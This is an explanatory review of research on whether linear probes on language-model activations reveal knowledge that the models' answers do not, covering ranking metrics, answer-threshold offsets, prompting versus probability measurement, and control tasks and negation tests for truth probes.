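The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for a question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They left out questions the model couldn't answer because they feared the probe would learn to detect those questions instead of learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

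### A worked example: who makes the Volvo B58?

The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the company that makes it is Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Here are the scores for Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?":

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
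| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability than every incorrect answer except "BMW", so the correct answer ranks higher in three pairs. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all six answers, so it adds none, and K is 3/8, or 0.375.

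Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two wins and a K of 0.25.

With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a win. "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". That makes five wins in eight comparisons, so K is 0.625.

The probe puts both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K and K* are both 1.

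This result is striking, but it covers only one question, and the evidence for hidden knowledge has to come from averages across questions. The probe scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so it would reject all six answers at the usual cut-off. "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" by only 0.015. A random ordering of the six answers would also put the two correct ones on top one time in 15.

### How large is the gap, and how deep?

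The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This is a relative increase, so going from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% increase.

The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Its size depends heavily on how you ask the model. P(True) was the best external score in every case, and its lead over the other two was especially large for Llama. Using only the probability of generating each answer would have shown much more "hidden" knowledge in Llama.

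For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never generated the reference answer. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also generated no other correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The probe might simply have learned to prefer some kinds of answers, though probably not the ones the model was most likely to give. It could have learned that preference from its training data, because the correct examples were the model's own top answers and the incorrect ones came from unusually random sampling. But it would then have ranked answers the model never generated near the bottom.

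Using the probe to select answers improved accuracy less than one might expect from the 40% figure. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe's top choice was right 32.0% of the time when the reference answer was added to every set of samples that lacked it. So for many questions, the probe could identify the correct answer, but none of the model's 1,000 samples contained it.

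### Right answers among many wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found hints of the same thing a year earlier. They first improved the probe by reading the activation at the answer itself instead of at the end of the reply, for example at "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". For Mistral-7b-instruct's answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA, this raised the probe's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score from output probabilities was 0.75.

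They then sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose among them. One question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon.

The totals are less one-sided:

| Model | Questions | Greedy answer | Most common of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
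| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Math | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Mistral-7b | TriviaQA | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral-7b | Math | 25% | 49% | 60% |

The fairest baseline for the probe is choosing the most common answer, because that method also uses all 30 samples. The probe scored 13 points higher than this baseline in one row of the results, no higher in another, and 3 points lower for the base version of Mistral on trivia.

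The gains came mainly from questions where the model was usually wrong or undecided. When Mistral-7b-instruct gave the same wrong trivia answer at least half the time but produced the right one at least once, the probe picked the right one in 53% of cases, compared with 15% for choosing among the samples at random. But when the model was mostly right, the probe's choice was correct only 89% of the time, compared with 99% for the most common answer.

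So the activations contain information about which answer is correct that the model's usual answer doesn't reflect. It's harder to say that the model "knows" about Blaenavon in a general sense, because when Orgad and colleagues applied a probe trained on one kind of task to another, it rarely did better than the output probabilities alone.

### Does the gap persist in newer and larger models?

The models above have at most 9 billion parameters. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 at three sizes, up to 32 billion. OLMo's training data is public, so they could find people and things whose names appear exactly once in it and write four-option multiple-choice questions about them.

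| Model size | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 63.3% | 84.3 |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 64.3% | 82.2 |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 67.7% | 84.3 |

The paper's summary presents the probe's 84% alongside the smallest model's 54% accuracy. The difference between these figures isn't meaningful, because the 84% measures how well a linear probe can separate correct from incorrect answers by their activations, while the 54% is the share of questions the model got right. Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values aren't comparable and rely on rankings across conditions instead.

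In the accuracy columns, the answers improve by almost 15 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the probe score barely changes. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raises the smallest model's accuracy by nearly 10 points but doesn't improve the largest model's. This suggests that small models hold some facts that a question alone doesn't bring out, and that larger models need less help.

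Researchers outside the companies can't probe the leading commercial models, but they can question them in more than one way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. To count as known, the fact must also be one the model gets right in four differently worded questions, two of which ask in the reverse direction. A model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

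GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all four. Still, the models recalled many of the facts with one prompt but not with another. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe may be recallable with the right prompt.

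Letting models think before answering is one way to reach this knowledge. In their experiments, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that reasoning brings out correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple factual questions. Reasoning might therefore have produced some of the answers that never came up in 1,000 tries, since all of those tries asked for a bare answer with no room to think.

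The gap can also appear when the prompt includes the correct answer and the model only has to choose it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, probes on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct option considerably more often than the model did.

On some tasks, prompting a better model works about as well as probing a weaker one. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) looked for rhetorical parallels in Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". On a ranking score from 0 to 1, probes on small Llama 3 models scored 0.93, while prompting the same models scored 0.17–0.18. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 from prompts alone.

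Another possible explanation for the Llama gap is that the probe had access to an easy shortcut that the prompted model didn't. Parallel phrases tend to be near each other, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. McGovern and colleagues removed this clue from the prompts by shuffling the candidates. For parallels between whole stories, where distance doesn't help, probing and prompting the Llama models both scored about 0.35.

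### Is the comparison fair?

Even apart from labels, a comparison between probing and prompting can be unfair if it uses a different measure for each. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, and its replies flagged 45% of the dangerous ones. A probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. The paper reports a "53-percentage-point gap between internal knowledge and output behaviour", which is the difference between an AUC and a detection rate.

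These are different measures. The 45% excludes the harmless cases, 84% of which the model handled correctly. The model's balanced accuracy was therefore about 65%, which is also the AUC for a yes-or-no answer. Comparing AUCs shrinks the gap to about 33 points.

The cases also came from two sources. Physicians wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were dangerous, and the other 200 were real patient messages, of which 12 were dangerous. A classifier that used only a case's source would have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues' probe reached 0.954 at layer 3, where a model has done little more than combine nearby words, so I would not attribute the full 98% to medical knowledge.

 

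A harder problem is that Gekhman and colleagues gave their probe 2,000 labeled questions but used none for P(True), whose single prompt contained no worked examples. They also say they didn't optimize the prompts for generating answers, and that a carefully written prompt might do significantly better.

The probe couldn't have learned from those labels who makes the Volvo B58, because the training set excluded the test facts. The probe also had enough data, since 1,000 questions worked nearly as well as 2,000. The labels mainly teach the probe what a correct answer looks like in this model's activations. The information that distinguishes "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group" must come from the model or from some superficial feature of the answers.

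But worked examples can help a prompt too, by showing the model what kind of answer is wanted. They raised the smallest OLMo model's score by almost 10 points. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, four examples closed most of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's. A comparison in which only the probe sees examples therefore mixes what the activations contain with the benefit of being shown the task.

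Fine-tuning the model on the same labels, as Liu and colleagues did, creates the opposite problem. It can change every weight in the model, so the new answers may reflect abilities that the original didn't have. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and adds only a few thousand weights. If the fine-tuned model does better than the probe, that shows the labels were valuable, but not that the right prompt would have gotten the same answers from the original model.

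CCS trains without labels, so it can't learn the answers from them. Its average lead over balanced prompting was only about a quarter of the lead of logistic regression trained with labels. Some of that difference is probably due to logistic regression fitting better, but it suggests roughly how much labels can add to the knowledge a probe appears to find.

Another option is to train a predictor on the output as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tries to predict, from the first few dozen tokens of a reply, whether the final answer will be correct. Among replies that hadn't yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. A language model fine-tuned to read the same visible text did better than the probe across questions, but the activations kept an advantage in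 comparing two answers to the same question, which is the comparison that K makes.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge is very demanding. The knowledge has to beat every possible method that uses output probabilities, and they tried three. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its activation has numbers, so someone with the exact probability of every next token could generally recover the final activation. A classifier trained on those probabilities could then do anything that a probe on the final layer can do. Under a literal reading of the definition, knowledge would count as hidden only if an earlier layer held it and the final layer had lost it. The experiments support the weaker claim that a probe trained on labels ranks answers better than three standard ways of scoring them with untuned prompts.

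## How much of the gap comes from misreading the model's answer?

Researchers usually compare a probe with the simplest reading of the model's answer, which is whichever of two words has the higher score. Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the probe's lead would remain if they read the same two scores more carefully. In their main test, most of the lead disappeared when they subtracted the same number from every margin between the two scores.

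### A model that says yes to everything

Their logic questions come from 30 proof structures, each written out for 20 subjects, giving 600 sets of premises, each with a conclusion that follows from them. They paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differs by a single edit. Most of the edits add or remove a negation. Others swap roles, so that a sentence about an application building and a module being tested becomes one about the module building and the application being tested.

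Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, although its margins had an AUC of 0.887 and a probe reached 0.964. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, and listing NO before YES in the prompt made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, the model answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were wrong.

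The probe, trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one, classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Valid conclusions mostly had higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero.

This threshold offset is 4.6 standard deviations, the distance of the average margin above zero. A standard deviation measures how widely the margins spread around their average, so a conclusion would have needed a margin far below the model's usual range to get a NO.

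Here are five invented margins with the same offset. They average 3.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.65.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.8 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 3.9 | YES | 1.1 | YES |
| valid | 3.5 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| valid | 3.0 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| invalid | 2.1 | YES | −0.7 | NO |

Subtracting 2.8, or any other number between 2.5 and 3.0, from each margin corrects both wrong answers. This doesn't change the order of the margins, so their AUC stays the same. If the conclusion with a margin of 3.0 had been invalid and the one at 2.5 valid, no constant could have made all five answers right.

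### Repairing the answers

Villuri and colleagues fitted the constant on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, as they had done with the probe. The constant was about 2.93 every time. It raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50.0% to 81.0%, closing 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe's.

Subtracting the median margin, which makes half the answers YES and half NO, gave the same 81.0% without labels. This works because half the conclusions were known to be valid. Someone who asks a model one question has neither a median nor labeled examples, so the correction is more useful to a researcher measuring what a model can do than to an ordinary user.

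One way to estimate the offset is to give the model a meaningless placeholder in place of real content and measure how far it leans toward YES. This raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimate changed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. A constant fitted to one wording of the question also worked less well on another.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers tried five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels had their ordinary meanings, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (the rank correlation was −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations the answers were no better than guesses. Some of this is arithmetic, since moving all the margins far enough to one side of zero will always make the answers useless. But the ranking also held steady as the offset moved, which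 arithmetic does not guarantee. For Phi-3.5-mini, the margin's AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across all 18 combinations.

In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" meaning that the premises support the conclusion and "A" that they don't. In one of these, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a margin AUC of 0.03, so it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters. Adding a constant to the margin can't fix this, though flipping its sign would.

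The training that makes chatbots agreeable doesn't fully explain the constant YES. Before that training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

### What worked examples change

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the small model's accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly as high as subtracting a constant had. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins for the same 1,120 questions with and without the examples. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mainly removed the model's bias toward YES and hardly improved its ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

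The two repairs aren't identical, though. The rank correlation between the margins before and after adding the examples was 0.79, so the examples reordered some of the questions. The repairs may get different questions right even though their accuracy is similar.

This finding helps with a problem in the earlier comparisons, where probes had labeled training data but prompts often had no examples. If examples mostly recenter the margins, leaving them out makes the model's yes-or-no accuracy look much too low but lowers its AUC only slightly. The finding comes from one model on one task, and the result could easily differ on a task whose format the model doesn't understand without examples.

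Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised its accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. Recentering can't explain this gain, because no cut-off on the original margins could do much better than 81%. The extra tokens give the model more computation.

### Larger models

The probe's advantage nearly vanishes in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
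|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced choice with fitted constant | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The difference in AUC between the probe and the margin shrinks from almost 0.08 to about 0.01. In the largest model, it is still statistically distinguishable from zero, but barely.

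The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 written answers wrong, and the probe was right on 63% of those. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly.

The largest model's written answers scored lower on logic than the middle model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as errors, not because of a threshold offset. The largest model got 93.7% of its other answers right.

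### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together suggest what has gone wrong. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | reading the activations |
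| Absent | low | low | neither |

"Concealed" means that a linear probe finds the information but the margin doesn't reflect it. It doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing, and the information could still be there in a more complicated form. The diagnosis also applies only to the prompt tested, because a different wording might produce a margin that separates the cases well.

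The small model's trouble with logic was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. To check that the method can also return a null result, the researchers made up a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes moves such as "3 units left" and "2 units up", and the model has to say whether the ant ends up at a given position. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so you can't tell it is wrong without following the moves. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

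Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was very little signal to find. The probe's low score is reassuring, because a probe that could find a signal in anything would be useless for diagnosis.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin captured less than half of the probe's lead over chance, compared with more than four-fifths in the logic test. So the margin doesn't always contain everything a probe finds. It seems to contain less of it when the model can only partly do the task, though two tasks are too few to be sure.

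The study has other limits. Both tasks are artificial and in English, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether changing the offset inside the model would change its answers. The logic probe also detects things other than logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, evidently because many invalid conclusions sound odd by themselves. But on conclusions with swapped roles, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so for those the probe depends heavily on the premises.

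### When a wrong answer looks wrong

The logic test allows only two answers, YES and NO. Many studies instead let the model write an answer and train a probe to predict whether it is correct. The probe might then be detecting something that anyone reading the answer could see.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the conclusions themselves, then comparing probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. Two other language models judged which conclusions were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on held-out material, while the probe reached 0.818. Combining the two didn't help. This is because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which simple text features can catch.

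The probe did better, at 0.856, when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, but the simple features scored 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on what an answer looks like, so a probe can do well on such labels without detecting whether the answer is right.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar result: selecting among finished answers by features such as length and token confidence worked about as well as using a probe. The paper also shows how hard it is to read a model before it answers. In one experiment, the probe used only the text before the line marked as the final answer, but in 56% of the answers the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. In a stricter test limited to the first 48 tokens, the probe picked the correct one of two answers to the same question 74% of the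 time, but on a second set of questions a language model fine-tuned on the visible text did about as well as the probe.

A probe's success on written answers needs to be compared with what can be inferred from the text alone. The activations may still contain information that the text doesn't. One-word trivia answers probably reveal less, since a wrong town in Wales looks much like the right one.

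### How much of the earlier evidence does this explain?

An offset can explain a gap only if the model's answers depend on a cut-off. Burns and colleagues moved the cut-off to balance the answers. This closed a little over half of the gap between prompting and CCS, their probe trained without labels, but only about a fifth of the gap between prompting and a probe trained with labels. The latter share ranged from 11% for GPT-J to 44% for DeBERTa. An offset therefore explains much less on these older models and more varied tasks than it did in the logic test.

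In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the largest gap was on the true-or-false claims in CREAK, where GPT-J's answers were about as accurate as coin flips. A model could get that score by giving nearly the same answer to everything or by having no idea which claims are true, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. On BoolQ, both models scored exactly 61.8%. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so both may have been saying yes to almost everything, and the probes were only slightly more accurate than that strategy. But on the science questions in SciQ, the method compares two answers to the same question, so a bias toward both answers cancels out and can't explain the probe's 4.5-point lead for GPT-J.

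On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, a model may favor one letter, such as "B", whatever the question. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* trained one probe to find the correct option and another to predict which option the model would choose. The second was often more than 90% accurate, and more accurate than the first. So the model's activations contain information about both the right answer and the choice it is about to make. A fixed preference for certain letters could account for some of the difference between the two, but measuring how much would require correcting for that preference.

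Some gaps remain even when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, their best probe had an AUC of 0.77, while prompting the model with worked examples gave 0.48. By the diagnosis above, this gap is concealment, at least for those prompts. But OPT-6.7b wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt may not have led it to judge the sentences.

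### Can an offset explain the ranking gap?

The strongest evidence for hidden knowledge is the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found by ranking correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A constant offset can't produce this gap, because subtracting the same number from every score keeps the answers in the same order. In the Volvo B58 example, shifting every score equally could make the model accept or reject all six answers without changing their ranking.

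An offset that differs between answers can change their ranking. "BMW" may get a high score partly because the model has seen the name so often, regardless of the question. Researchers could try to correct for this by scoring each answer without the question and subtracting that score. Gekhman and colleagues' length adjustment corrects one such bias, but not a preference for familiar names.

Their measure also counts a tie as a loss. If the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counted as half a win, as it does in AUC, P(True)'s result on the Volvo question would rise from 0.625 to 0.69. The tie may be a rounding error. The P(True) values above one half in that example are 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926, which match 251/256, 241/256 and 237/256, as you would expect if the computer stored these probabilities in a compact format with steps of 1/256. If many candidate answers were tied for this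 reason, P(True) would look worse than it is and the gap would look larger.

The objections about labels and prompts still apply, since the probe learned from labeled examples and the prompt for P(True) contained none. Examples barely changed the ranking in the logic test, which gives some reason to doubt that they would close a ranking gap. But Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was much more informative with examples than without.

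A more recent paper, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found far less knowledge of this kind. The researchers trained probes on two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Across all questions, the probes were good at predicting which answers would be right. But when the probes had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, their AUC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. The probes had mostly learned which questions the model could answer.

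The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xi and colleagues read the activation just before the final answer and trained their probe on ordinary samples of right and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues read the activations after the model had processed a proposed answer, and designed their training set to keep the probe from learning which questions are easy. The studies also used different models, and reasoning may already have brought out some of what a probe would otherwise find. Still, a high AUC across many questions is poor evidence that a model "knows" the answer to a question it gets wrong.

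### Asking for a judgment or measuring a probability

All of the readings so far ask the model about a statement or question. Linguists can also measure how likely the model is to produce a sentence. For example, to test whether a model has learned that "keys" needs a plural verb, you can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". Or you can quote those words to the model and ask which verb should come next.

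Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these approaches on six models, from a small Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In four experiments, the models had to

- predict the last word of a sentence,
- choose the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview",
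- judge whether a single sentence was good English, and
- choose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

Measuring probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Every model that did better than chance was also more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one at a time.

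Hu and Levy argue that a question tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can report the result of applying it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the rule. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. The case for hidden knowledge is similar, but here the better measurement comes from the output probabilities and needs no probe.

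The direct method is harder to apply to facts than to grammar. A grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical version can differ by one short word, so little besides grammar affects the difference in their probabilities. But the probability of "The Volvo B58 is made by BMW" also depends on how common the names are and what people tend to write about, and a model can give a high probability to a popular falsehood. Hu and Levy also used only three kinds of prompts, all without worked examples.

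Later studies found that the advantage of direct measurement depends on model size. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar. Measuring probabilities was more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for models at or above that size. Both methods did well, yet they agreed only weakly after correcting for chance (a kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a model's answers were based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Song and colleagues found that they did not when the other model was nearly identical, such as a copy trained from a different random start.

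Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. If Mary gave her teacher one book and her friend another, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. All 17 models beat chance when he compared the probabilities they gave to the sentences in such pairs. Small models did worse when asked which sentence was better, but the largest Gemma 4 model did much better, reaching 95.3% with one of the prompts. Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or boldface unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences unreliable. Consistent with this, replacing the capitals with random symbols generally hurt results more when he compared probabilities than when he asked the model to choose.

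Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time worked worst. A constant bias toward "yes" or "no" can't be the reason, because Pasternak counted an item as correct whenever the margin for "yes" was higher for the good sentence than for the bad one, and the bias cancels out of that comparison. The margin was often higher for the bad sentence, even though the same models could rank the two correctly when the prompt included both.

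## What else might a truth probe be detecting?

Reading a model's answers more carefully closes only part of the gap between answers and probes. The remaining gap is evidence of unreported knowledge only if the probes detect truth. They might instead detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people repeat a claim. Even a probe that detects truth may pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers test for these two problems in different ways.

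### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on the same activations with meaningless labels and checked how well the probes learned them (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*).

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tests probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to compute these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

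| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is barely better than the linear probe at tagging parts of speech but much better at memorizing, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo computes parts of speech.

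Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, while the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution to the control task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74% on the control task, even though other tests suggested it had learned very little by itself. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the control task from any activations.

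Truth probes need a different control, because each statement usually appears only once. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the real ones, so the probes depended on something the model had learned.

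A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

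A probe can have high selectivity, meaning that it does far better on real labels than on random ones, without detecting truth. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as an indication that the activations encode the property being probed. But if a model represents whether a claim is widely believed, a probe trained on well-known facts could detect that instead of truth and still be highly selective. Catching this requires testing the probe on true statements that few people believe or false ones that many do.

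### The word "not"

Negating statements is a simple way to separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated, after extra training |
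|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six probes in the middle column did worse than guessing. A misplaced threshold can't explain that, since calling every statement true would score about 50%. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, so the word changed these probes' outputs, but far too little for them to classify the statements reliably.

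For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about the other subject to the training set. This helped less than they expected. However, the negations made up only about 3% of the training set, and the plain versions may have lowered accuracy, because a probe that has memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true is likely to get its negation wrong.

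They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Their many candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Better training data can rule out some of these but not easily all of them, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and those tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

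Bao and colleagues suspected that the problem was in the language model rather than the probe, since no probe can find a consistent representation of truth in a model that lacks one. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using increasingly capable models.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
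| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Probes transferred to negations more often in more capable models. In those models, the kind of probe also made little difference, which supports the idea that the model matters more. But the researchers counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe can score above 0.5 and still make many mistakes. The trend also has an exception in Marks and Tegmark's results, where a probe trained only on plain statements about cities transferred worse to negations in the larger model.

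### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on simple statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on other forms of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes transferred to pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or", though "or" was harder for half of the topics. They also transferred to exam questions and trivia. On the exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. This would be surprising if probes mainly learned the quirks of their training sets. It may be because an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know many of the exam answers, so the correct labels often don't match anything in its activations.

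Worked examples in the prompt usually helped the probes. The examples helped almost as much when three of the five had wrong answers, so the probes seem to have responded to whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the example answers were.

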